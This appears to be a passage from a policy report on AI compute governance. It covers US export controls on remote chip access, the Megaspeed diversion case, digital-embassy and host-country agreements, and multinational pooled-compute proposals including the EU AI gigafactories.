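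The restriction applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States. EconoTimes reports that senators wrote to the Commerce Department on 12 November about remote access, smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

### Five countries with a special licence requirement

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the data centre has Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips may end up with unauthorised users. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

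Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The exemption does not cover remote access. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips without a licence for the destination, but it still needs a licence if it will give Chinese customers remote access to more than 12 million TPP.

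The rule also puts pressure on governments, because BIS plans to watch for countries that tolerate evasion, which could face penalties such as import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the American export control system. A government that never agreed to the American rules may therefore have to help enforce them or risk losing trade. Singapore's position is especially awkward because it was a founding member of the American-led Pax Silica.

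### The Megaspeed case

The rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought servers with Nvidia chips. Investigators in two countries suspected that some of the equipment had not gone to its declared destination. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it diverted chips to China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

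Both governments have published accounts of their investigations. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. American agents and Singaporean police then visited the company and interviewed its chief executive, and the Department of Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation.

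Singapore had been investigating separately since February 2025. The government says in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that it learned of the American interest only on the day of the visit, 24 June. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Police needed records from other countries to find out whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore.

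Investigators particularly wanted information from Supermicro, an American server supplier. The ministry says that the company cooperated only to a limited extent and that American authorities gave little help despite repeated requests. In February 2026 police concluded that they did not have enough evidence against the former chief executive over the declarations. They issued the executive a warning for giving investigators inaccurate information, and Singapore barred the executive from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

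On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Applications to supply them now face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the official notice cites a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but does not say that diversion took place. This standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, so BIS can act sooner.

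Accounts differ on whether American officials handled the case properly. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises reporting by *The New York Times*, based largely on unnamed officials. In this account, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from a senior Commerce official. Commerce later paused its work at the Department of Justice's request. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". As of 1 December 2026, no charges against Megaspeed were public.

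It is also unclear what Nvidia knew. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, but that the company had complied with export controls. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could show what warnings the company received. A specific warning would make it harder for Nvidia to argue legally that it did not know of a later diversion.

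### How much of this the United States can enforce

Even the undisputed parts of the Megaspeed case suggest that enforcement is slow. About 17 months passed between the visit and the blacklisting, and the inquiry had begun the year before. Nvidia's decision to stop sales limited the damage, but any chips already diverted could have been in use the whole time. A chip has a useful life of about four years, and much of that may pass before investigators establish where it is.

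The investigators also depended on other people's consent. Singapore describes the American check as voluntary and says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. It can prosecute fraud under its own laws, and charged four people and four companies in related cases between February 2025 and July 2026. But false declarations are hard to prove if the supplier's records are in the United States and the servers have been moved to Malaysia.

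Singapore and the United States investigated Megaspeed separately for several months. An early agreement to share sales records and shipping data might have helped both, whether or not Megaspeed had broken any rules. The two countries have since cooperated more closely. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) reported senior-level talks in Washington in mid-November. Ten days later, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reported that Singapore was working with the United States to enforce the chip controls. The timing suggests that the new licence requirement may have added to the pressure on Singapore to cooperate, but Singapore also has a reputation as a trading hub to protect.

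The Department of Justice says that prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. That figure counts charges rather than convictions. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had nevertheless brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

Remote access may be even harder to police than smuggling. A smuggled server leaves a shipping record and has a physical location, whereas a rental contract can change overnight without any equipment moving, and the customer may be a shell company. However, the data centre stays in a known place, and its operator can cut off the customer at once. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether operators check their customers honestly and whether anyone oversees the operators.

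### Objections and the American reply

China's government calls the controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes. Allied governments complain that Washington sets the rules alone and then changes them. In less than two years it published a worldwide system, abandoned it, drafted another and withdrew that too. A company planning a data centre that will operate for 15 years can't easily rely on rules that change this often.

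The way BIS adopted the November rule adds to this concern. The rule took effect three days after its release and two months before the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written.

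Companies in the five listed countries also have reason to object to the exception for American firms. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers needs a licence, while an American competitor in Malaysia only has to satisfy the reporting rules. A three-month licensing delay could cost a 100 MW site about $178 million, based on the Carnegie estimate for an American site. The rule could therefore push customers towards American cloud companies even where those companies pose no smaller security risk.

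The United States replies that renting a chip can give a Chinese developer much the same benefit as buying it, so the rules should treat the two alike. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that rented compute could support weapons development, cyberattacks and disinformation. It also says the United States still wants other countries to adopt American technology for legitimate purposes.

This is a good argument for restricting remote access, but it doesn't justify the separate requirement for operators without Chinese customers. A better reason for that requirement is that American authorities can demand records from an American parent company and punish it at home, while a foreign firm is much harder to investigate, as the Megaspeed case shows. BIS could still offer the same exemption to foreign operators that accepted equivalent reporting and inspections.

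US policy towards China also weakens the American case. The January 2026 rule allows licensed direct sales of chips such as the H200, and EconoTimes has reported that, according to US records, more than 879,000 AI chips have been approved for China. Those chips may not all have been delivered, and licensed sales do come with conditions. But it is hard to persuade Malaysia to investigate a Chinese customer that rents 800 H100s when Washington may let that customer buy similar chips directly.

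## Agreements between host countries and foreign users

An export licence settles whether advanced chips may go to a country, but the country where they arrive sets terms of its own. The host offers land, electricity and legal protection. A foreign company or government brings the chips and the money, and the host gets tax revenue, jobs or a share of the computing capacity in return. An agreement between them has to answer at least six questions:

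| Clause | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Governing law | Whose courts can demand the data or decide a dispute |
| Inviolability | Whether the host's officials can enter the building or seize the equipment |
| Power supply | How much electricity the host promises, from when and at what price |
| Priority in a shortage | Who loses electricity or computing time first |
| Inspection | Who can check what the chips are doing |
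| Exit | How much notice each party must give and who keeps the equipment |

Agreements can easily leave unclear which users have priority when power is short. Suppose a 100 MW site reserves 60 MW for a foreign government and 10 MW for local universities, and sells the remaining 30 MW to commercial customers. If the grid can supply only 80 MW one winter, the agreement could make the commercial customers absorb the whole 20 MW cut. Without such a clause, the operator will probably protect whoever pays most, while the host government will want to protect its own users.

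### Estonia's digital embassy in Luxembourg

The most developed agreements of this kind concern digital embassies. A digital embassy is a data facility that is protected by treaty and holds one state's data in another country under the first state's law. Estonia, which runs most of its public services online, created the first one after large cyberattacks in 2007. It keeps backups in Luxembourg of ten important datasets, including its land, business and population registers, according to e-Estonia (2020).

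Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg in June 2017 rather than argue that the Vienna Convention of 1961, which protects ordinary embassies, also covers a data centre. Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* quotes Laura Kask, who explained that Estonia didn't want to be the first to test that argument in court. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill to approve the treaty in Luxembourg's parliament, includes the treaty's text. The Luxembourg government's commentary notes that the data centre is not legally an embassy and that its staff get no immunity.

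The treaty gives Estonia strong protection against Luxembourg's own authorities. No Luxembourg official may enter the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or similar emergency. The equipment is immune from legal process, and the data count as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or seize. Luxembourg must also protect the site as well as it protects its own.

Disputes that Estonia and Luxembourg can't settle go to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. Either country can leave the agreement with 24 months' notice, after which Luxembourg may hand the data only to an authorised Estonian representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify one, it must protect the data as it does its own archives until a legal representative appears. This rule would matter if a foreign power occupied Estonia.

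The treaty covers the other clauses in much less detail. It requires Luxembourg to provide the premises "in full working condition" but does not separately promise electricity, and it leaves the cost and conditions of the lease to the two governments' IT authorities. If an emergency interrupts communications, the site gets the same priority as a diplomatic mission. Estonia may not use the premises for other purposes or in breach of international law, but Luxembourg has no right to inspect them.

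Inspection matters little for backups of a land register, but it would be very important if the building held 50,000 AI chips. If a treaty like this one covered an AI data centre, the host could not inspect it without the guest's approval. The guest could agree in advance to admit inspectors, but a state that wanted to hide a training run would refuse.

### Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

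In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would extend the idea from storing government records to running AI for foreign customers. It describes three kinds of hub, each a data centre or a separate part of one:

| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | The guest country's |
| Extended | An approved operator, with guarantees from the guest government | The guest country's |
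| Virtual | A service provider in Saudi Arabia | For customers' content, that of the country where the customer is based |

Private and extended hubs would need an agreement between the host and foreign governments. According to the law firm Bird & Bird's *KSA*, foreign courts could order the provider in a virtual hub to disclose or preserve a customer's data. A German company could therefore use a data centre in Riyadh and remain answerable to German courts for the data it stores there.

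Saudi Arabia would keep wide powers over the hubs. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* explains that the authorities could act against a virtual hub if they reasonably considered that its content might harm the kingdom or another state. The Council of Ministers could end any arrangement on grounds of national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ended. For private and extended hubs, the agreement between the governments would set how long the protections lasted after the arrangement ended. For virtual hubs, the transition could be as short as 120 days, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*.

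A customer could move its data in 120 days. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer about 13 million gigabytes in that time, far more than a small country's registers or a model's weights. But 120 days is much too short to replace the computing capacity, since a new data centre often waits two years or more for power. The customer would have to rent chips elsewhere, possibly during a shortage. Even Estonia's 24 months would be tight for a state that had to build its own AI site.

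The draft has apparently not become law. *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, by the law firm CMS, describes it as not enacted, and DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) does not include it in a list of nine new Saudi instruments on AI and data. Foreign governments can treat the draft as a sign of what Saudi Arabia might offer, but can't yet rely on its protections.

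### The World Economic Forum's framework

The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain & Company, contains a framework for negotiating digital embassies. It groups the issues under political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. The framework is voluntary and meant to support agreements between governments, not replace them.

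Governments can choose between a treaty, like Estonia's, and a host law, like Bahrain's, which lets foreign law apply to designated cloud facilities after case-by-case approval. A host law is quicker because the two states don't have to negotiate every protection, but the host's parliament can presumably change it without the other state's consent.

The framework's most useful advice is about day-to-day operation. It recommends logging every request the host makes for access to data, and having an independent body, such as a joint commission, regularly review audits and technical records. It advises operators to practise moving work to another site, and guests to avoid depending on one supplier's software. The World Economic Forum also suggests time-limited protections so that a surge in the host's own demand does not displace the guest.

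This last suggestion is the opposite of the priority for local users that many hosts want. The two can coexist only if the contract states how much capacity each group gets. The framework gives no formula for dividing capacity, and it works better as a checklist than as a draft treaty.

### What a treaty cannot protect

A digital embassy treaty binds only the two states that sign it. It can prohibit the host's police from copying a database, but it does not bind a third country that makes the chips or launches a missile at the data centre.

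American export licences depend on the destination country and the buyer's parent company, so giving a data centre embassy status doesn't by itself change what may be shipped there. Computer Weekly nevertheless reported in May 2025 that some analysts and industry insiders expected the embassy status in the Saudi law to help the kingdom get restricted American chips. Nvidia's first deal with Saudi Arabia, for 18,000 chips, came before the draft law had taken effect.

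The host country partly controls the electricity supply. It can promise by treaty to supply a site with 100 MW and to put it ahead of other customers in a shortage, but it can't supply power that the grid does not have. A foreign user that needs certainty will want its own generators and fuel, or a payment for every hour without power.

Military attack is the hardest risk to reduce by agreement. Bahrain was among the first countries to offer foreign data this kind of legal protection, but that did not stop Iran from damaging Amazon's operations there. Estonia could cope fairly easily with losing its Luxembourg site because the site holds backups. But a country that ran its hospitals' AI systems on chips abroad would lose the service itself unless it had paid for spare capacity in a second country.

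Legal remedies can also be slow. If either side fails to appoint an arbitrator under the Estonian treaty, three months must pass before anyone can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. In the Carnegie model, a disconnected 100 MW site would lose nearly $600 million in revenue in that time. An agreement for an AI data centre should therefore require the host to keep the site running until the arbitrators decide.

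### Hosting in exchange for access

In July 2025 OpenAI announced a data centre at Narvik in northern Norway, which has plenty of cheap hydroelectric power. Nscale, a British AI cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, would each own half of it. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gives a planned capacity of 230 MW and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. The first phase would use only about 20 MW, according to The Star's *OpenAI to build its first European data centre in Norway, with partners* (2025), and Aker was still working with a local power company to secure the rest of the power.

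OpenAI wrote that Aker and Nscale would "work to provide priority access" to Norwegian start-ups and researchers. Surplus capacity would go to users in Britain, the Nordic countries and northern Europe. The announcement contains no amount, price or duration for the Norwegian share. Norwegian users could hardly enforce it, because OpenAI was describing what two other companies would try to do.

OpenAI never became the site's direct customer. It had wanted about half of the capacity, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026), but could not agree terms with Nscale. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in April to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips there, on top of an earlier commitment worth $6.2 billion. OpenAI says it will use computing power in Norway through Microsoft. By then Nscale had also absorbed the joint venture,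 with Aker becoming Nscale's largest shareholder, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*

The promise to local users may have survived these changes, but its value depends on how much capacity Microsoft's contracts leave free. A host country that wants priority for its own researchers would do better to write that priority into the building permit, the grid connection or the lease before the operator rents out the chips.

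France's agreement with the UAE involves governments more directly. In February 2025 the two presidents discussed a framework that included a 1 GW AI campus in France. *UAE French Presidents discuss bilateral ties in Paris* (2025), the official summary on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, also mentions purchases of advanced chips and "Virtual Data Embassies" in both countries. It describes these as areas the leaders intended to explore rather than as obligations.

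The campus has since become a joint venture between the Emirati investment fund MGX, the French public investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI company Mistral and Nvidia. École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) gives a target of 1.4 GW for the site near Paris. In June 2026 the partners announced plans for up to 3 GW across France, including a second site, according to Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026).

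The public announcements cover ownership and size, but there appears to be no public figure for how much computing power, if any, is reserved for either country. The UAE gets a stake in a large European project and France gets foreign investment in a site under its own law, but this does not necessarily guarantee either country use of the chips.

The French government can't fully guarantee the timetable either. The first site is in Fouju, a village of 650 people. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* reports that some residents are worried and that the regional environment authority called the project's scale "extraordinary". Atlantico's *Quand les recours paralysent l’avenir* (2026), an opinion column critical of the project's opponents, says that lawsuits are blocking construction.

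A customer who buys capacity in advance has a clearer claim to it. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations, including ASML and the French public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, have bought multi-year units of computing power from Mistral. A government could secure access for its universities in the same way. The buyer takes the risk that the data centre opens late, so the contract should specify refunds or substitute capacity elsewhere.

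In Abu Dhabi, by contrast, the UAE hosts American companies. The UAE Embassy's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) presents the planned campus as a way to meet the region's demand for computing, but the UAE's main benefit is access to American chips.

### Who can threaten whom once the site is running

A company can choose another country before it builds a data centre, but once the site is built, the host can tax it, seize it or cut off its electricity, and the company can't move the building. Economists call this shift in power the obsolescing bargain, a term from studies of foreign investment in industries such as mining and oil. Data centres differ from mines because their chips, which are their most valuable part, wear out or become outdated in about four years, and the host usually can't replace them on its own.

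A two-stage example with invented figures shows how this affects the host's choice. The first stage is the four years in which the original chips work, and the second is the four years after the supplier replaces them. A host that honours the agreement gets $0.8 billion in tax and reserved capacity in each stage. If it seizes the site at the start, it earns $1.2 billion in each stage for which it has working chips. This is less than the owner would have earned, because the host loses foreign customers and technical support. The table gives the host's total gain in billions of dollars.

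| | Supplier delivers new chips | Supplier withholds new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Host honours the agreement | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Host seizes the site | 2.4 | 1.2 |

If the host expects new chips whatever it does, it earns more by seizing the site (2.4) than by honouring the agreement (1.6). If it expects the supplier to withhold chips after a seizure, it earns more by honouring the agreement (1.6) than by seizing the site (1.2). The result therefore depends on whether the supplier would carry out its threat.

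During a chip shortage, a supplier would probably refuse to sell to a host country that had seized a foreign user's data centre. The supplier could sell the same chips to another buyer at a similar price, so refusing would cost it almost nothing. The US government would probably also refuse a licence for a seized site. If chips were plentiful, the supplier would lose a sale by refusing, and would weigh that loss against the risk of encouraging other hosts to seize sites. China can't yet offer much of an alternative, because Huawei makes too few chips.

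The threat also works only if good behaviour is rewarded. Let q be the chance that the supplier's government stops deliveries even though the host has kept its promises. Honouring the agreement is then worth 0.8 + 0.8(1 − q), and it beats seizure only if:

1.6 − 0.8q > 1.2, or q < 0.5

A host that thinks it will probably lose its chips anyway has little reason not to seize the site. Unpredictable American export rules therefore put American data centres abroad at greater risk. The risk also rises when something increases the immediate value of the installed chips, such as a war in which the host wants them for its own military.

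Smaller threats by the host, such as cutting off electricity for a week, are more believable than seizure. In the example, the host earns about $17 million a month from the site, while the Carnegie site brings its owner nearly $200 million a month. A week without electricity would therefore hurt the owner far more than the host. The host could use the threat to demand a higher tax, and the owner would often pay.

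The owner's best response is to leave, but that is expensive. The owner could move the computing equipment, subject to export rules, but the rest of a 100 MW site costs roughly $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, and much of it would stay behind. The owner would also lose months or years waiting for power somewhere else. Oil and mining companies have long protected themselves with stabilisation clauses, which fix taxes and other rules for a set period. Data centre agreements could include them too. The host's concern for its reputation also gives the owner some protection, at least while the host hopes to attract more sites.

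A company that withholds chips from a site it owns abroad loses revenue, and its home government bears much less of that loss. If the host country has kept its promises, a threat to withhold chips is therefore less credible from the company than from the government. This gives host countries more reason to worry about a dispute with the US government than about one with Microsoft.

### What energy-rich poorer countries can obtain

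Some developing countries have electricity that they can't easily sell, such as hydroelectric power in East Africa or geothermal power in Indonesia, because they lack the transmission lines to carry it to customers. Cornell (2026) argues in *Powering data centers in emerging markets* that data centres built nearby could use this electricity. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published the paper, and a Turkish energy company supported the work.

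A host country would earn little from selling electricity alone. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW data centre running all year would use about $44 million worth of electricity. A right to 5% of its computing capacity would be worth about $120 million a year at the Carnegie model's starting rents, nearly three times as much.

A data centre's owner would have strong reasons to refuse to give the host country a free share of its capacity. In the Carnegie model, giving away 5% of the capacity would cost the owner of an American site about $850 million, roughly twice what free electricity would save. A poor country can't expect to trade cheap power for a large free share of the chips, especially if foreign customers already distrust it as a host, as Lokshin's trade model assumes.

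A right to buy capacity at the market price is easier to get, because it costs the owner much less. It would still be useful when chips are scarce and local universities would otherwise be served last. A country with few AI developers may not be able to use all its computing hours at first, so the agreement could let the government resell those it doesn't need.

The host can also ask for electricity. Cornell cites World Bank figures showing that firms in low- and middle-income countries have ten to fifteen power cuts a month on average, compared with fewer than one in rich countries. Data centres there often need backup systems and their own generators, which can add 10–20% to a project's cost. That estimate dates from 2019, and the share is probably lower for AI sites because chips make up most of their cost. If the operator has to build a power station anyway, the host could require it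 to build a slightly larger one and supply nearby homes. The host should also settle in advance who gets power during a shortage, because a data centre that kept running while a nearby hospital had no electricity would quickly lose public support.

Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, had a stronger position. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and developers moved across the border. Johor's capacity grew from 10 MW in 2021 to 1.6 GW by early 2026, according to Cornell. With so many applicants, its officials could be selective. To protect water and power supplies, they rejected nearly a third of 14 applications in the first five months of 2024. Johor's advantage was its location beside a rich market that had run out of room, which a remote country with a large river can't easily copy.

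## Data centres that several countries own or share

Countries that can't attract a large data centre on acceptable terms can pay for one together. Pooled compute, meaning capacity that several states fund and share by agreed rules, makes most sense for training models. A training run costs the same whether one country uses the finished model or twenty do, so each new member lowers the cost for the others. Sharing saves much less on answering requests, because that cost grows with the number of users.

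### Three forms of pooled compute

| | One joint site | Linked national sites | Shared purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | All members, by an agreed formula | Each state for its own site, plus a share of the links | A private owner builds, and the states pay for computing time |
| Who decides | A council of members | Each state at home, and a joint body for common work | The owner, within the limits of the contract |
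| Who gets time | Members or their researchers, by agreed shares or by competition | Usually local users first, then partners | The buyers, according to what they paid for |
| Whose law applies | The host's, as modified by treaty | Each host's at its own site | The law named in the contract, plus the host's |

A joint site gives members the largest single cluster for their money, but the host country has the same power over it as over any foreign data centre on its territory. A treaty like the one that protects Estonia's data backups in Luxembourg could limit that power. With linked national sites, members don't have to agree on a location and the project can survive the loss of one of them, but a single training run is harder to carry out. Buying computing time from a company is probably quickest and spares governments the construction risk, but they own nothing when the contract ends.

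### Three proposals for joint AI development

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some chips, but not enough of each to build frontier models (the most capable of their time) alone. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the Paris Peace Forum.

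The hardware for a leading cluster is projected to cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Ten equal partners would pay about $2 billion each. The projection may well be too low, since a one-gigawatt site already costs nearly $40 billion.

The partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, so that its best researchers could work together. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and those that contributed more would get greater access and licensing rights. Appointed managers would run the project, overseen by the member states. The founders would choose whether to license the models or release them openly.

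The blueprint contains few restrictions and does not limit what companies or other countries may develop. Its main restriction is that the partnership should rely as little as possible, for its own computing, on data centres that are in non-member states or belong to foreign companies.

Some of the blueprint's evidence is weaker than it looks. It says that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure would include a Canadian at a Californian company, whom the partnership would still have to recruit. Abecassis and colleagues also assumed that Europe would have five large sites by 2027, which it will not. They acknowledge that the partnership would in practice need American chips, so American export licences would still matter.

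*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a US-led partnership, alongside an international inspection agency and an agreement on chip exports. American allies and private companies would take part, and the largest training runs would move to shared facilities with extensive security controls. The partnership would start with a pilot project, and investment would grow if the pilot went well. The remaining frontier projects would then join, and agreements with adversaries would come last.

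At first, companies could continue their own frontier work, subject to national regulation. If the later stages succeeded, the allies would have no separate frontier projects. Belfield expects this arrangement to be safer and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or single states. The argument depends on training runs becoming too expensive for almost everyone else, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or advances in distributed training would weaken it. Allies would also have to trust the United States to lead, which is harder after two years of changing export rules.

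The most restrictive proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis put forward in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most tasks. MAGIC would be the world's only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everybody else's advanced development, but work on systems for particular tasks could continue. The consortium would operate under high security and share the benefits among its members. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately do not address whether governments would agree to the moratorium or how they would enforce it.

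These proposals differ most over whether another frontier developer makes the world safer. The blueprint would add one, and Abecassis and colleagues hope its commitment to responsible development would attract scarce researchers and push rivals to improve. But researchers also go where pay and access to chips are best. MAGIC would end the race if everyone obeyed, but it would also concentrate enormous power in one institution. No independent developer would be left to expose its mistakes, and a secret project outside it would face no competition.

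### Comparisons with CERN, Airbus and Intelsat

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for a joint site. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. An AI partnership could easily adopt this method of payment, but CERN's openness would be harder to copy. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. If an AI partnership published its model weights, it would give its main product to rivals and criminals.

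A shared AI data centre would also need to be built faster than CERN's collider. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994 and started it in 2008, whereas AI chips are outdated in about four years. If a council took three years to choose a site, most of a chip generation's useful life would pass in that time.

Airbus is a better comparison for a project that has to compete commercially. European governments backed it with loans from 1970 and divided the work among their countries. It relied on American engines at first, so dependence on an American component doesn't rule out success. But Airbus took about three decades to overtake Boeing in deliveries, and dividing the work caused problems. Its A380 airliner was about two years late, partly because German and French engineers used incompatible versions of their design software for the wiring. Governments that divided an AI project by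 nationality could expect similar problems.

Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communication satellites, had the most useful rule for sharing capacity. It adjusted each member's investment to match its use of the system, and votes were largely based on investment. This rule would transfer well to data centres because computing time is as easy to meter as telephone traffic. Members also had to consult Intelsat before setting up rival international systems that might harm it economically, a much milder form of the exclusivity that MAGIC would need. Unlike a satellite, a data centre is in one member's territory, which gives that member physical control of the equipment. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competitors had ended its dominance.

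### EuroHPC and the AI factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) already pools computing on a large scale by buying supercomputers and giving researchers and companies access to them. According to its slides for potential bidders, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members. EU programmes provide €4.1 billion, which national governments match.

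Access to the supercomputers generally depends on who funded them. The EU paid half the cost of JUPITER, a German machine with 24,000 graphics processors, and EuroHPC awards the EU's share of the computing time through open calls. German funders paid the rest and control the remaining time. The largest machine in preparation, Alice Recoque in France, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The blueprint gave 2026 as the expected date.

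EuroHPC also oversees 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries. These centres are attached to its supercomputers and give start-ups and small companies free support. They are far smaller than the sites that the IEA calls AI factories. Thirteen cheaper "antennas" serve countries that don't want to pay for a supercomputer of their own, but their users depend on a machine in another country. The EU covers up to half of an antenna's eligible costs, to a maximum of €5 million, according to Casadomo (2025), a Spanish trade news site.

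### The planned gigafactories

The EU now wants up to seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. The June slides give these minimum sizes, in H100-equivalents, and EU payments per site:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
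| EU money for expansion | €400 million | €800 million |

At full size, the seven sites together would have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents. By the rule of thumb, they would need about 600 MW, a little more than the average for one site among the 93 in the IEA's count. The gigafactories would add a lot of computing capacity in Europe, but it would still be far behind the United States.

The EU's payments would total €5 billion, and participating states must at least match them. Private investors would provide the other €20 billion of the headline €30 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. Most of the public money is uncertain. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), a critical analysis by the digital policy think tank Open Future, notes that the EU has committed only €1 billion. The other €4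 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which starts in 2028. Even if the states matched the committed €1 billion, only about 7% of the €30 billion would be firm public money.

The sites will be privately owned. The tender commits the governments to buying computing time once a site is running, although EU law would have let them help pay for the equipment. The EU's purchases can equal at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, so the public share is at most about a third if national governments match that. The owners have to raise all the money to build the sites and get some of it back through quarterly payments for computing time they have delivered.

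For a large site, the public purchases could reach €2 billion, or about $2.3 billion. That is nearly a year's revenue, at the starting rate, for the 100 MW site in the Carnegie model, which has similar capacity. Over five years, the money would therefore buy a little less than a fifth of what such a site sells. The share would be larger if rents fell or if public users got the discount EuroHPC expects.

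A private consortium would run each gigafactory, led by a company or other body under EU control. A public governance body would have to approve major changes of ownership or purpose, as well as access for customers from countries that raise security concerns. The Commission and each national authority that pays would have one member each on this body. EU law would apply, supplemented by the host state's law, and EU courts would decide disputes. All data would have to stay in the EU.

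The public buyers may pass on their computing time or resell it. The owners can sell the rest, but the slides limit users to "like-minded" countries, such as members of the OECD or Pax Silica. Large American cloud companies may be among the main customers. Open Future argues that this undermines the aim of making Europe less dependent on them. The objection is reasonable, but without such customers there might be too little demand for some sites to be built.

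Relying on American chips also conflicts with the aim of independence. EuroHPC JU asked for infrastructure immune from foreign interference and, in the same slides, required owners of American chips to comply with American restrictions on their use. European courts, which can decide contract disputes, cannot order the US government to license replacement chips.

National interests limit the pooling further. Each government's financial support is tied to a site in one country. Consortia may propose cross-border projects, and the slides specify how the EU would split its spending on computing time between the sites. If sites in two countries both reach full size, the EU spends the same amount at each. If only one does, the EU divides its money in proportion to the number of comparable chips at each site. With 75,000 chips in Spain and 25,000 in Portugal, for example, three-quarters of the money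 would go to the Spanish site. The rule doesn't cover which researchers get the computing time.

### Why the gigafactories are late

The European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in its AI gigafactories initiative by 20 June 2025, when it planned three to five sites, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). These did not commit anyone to invest. In December the Commission postponed the formal tender until early 2026, according to Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025). The legal basis came into force in January, but EuroHPC did not open the tender until 30 July.

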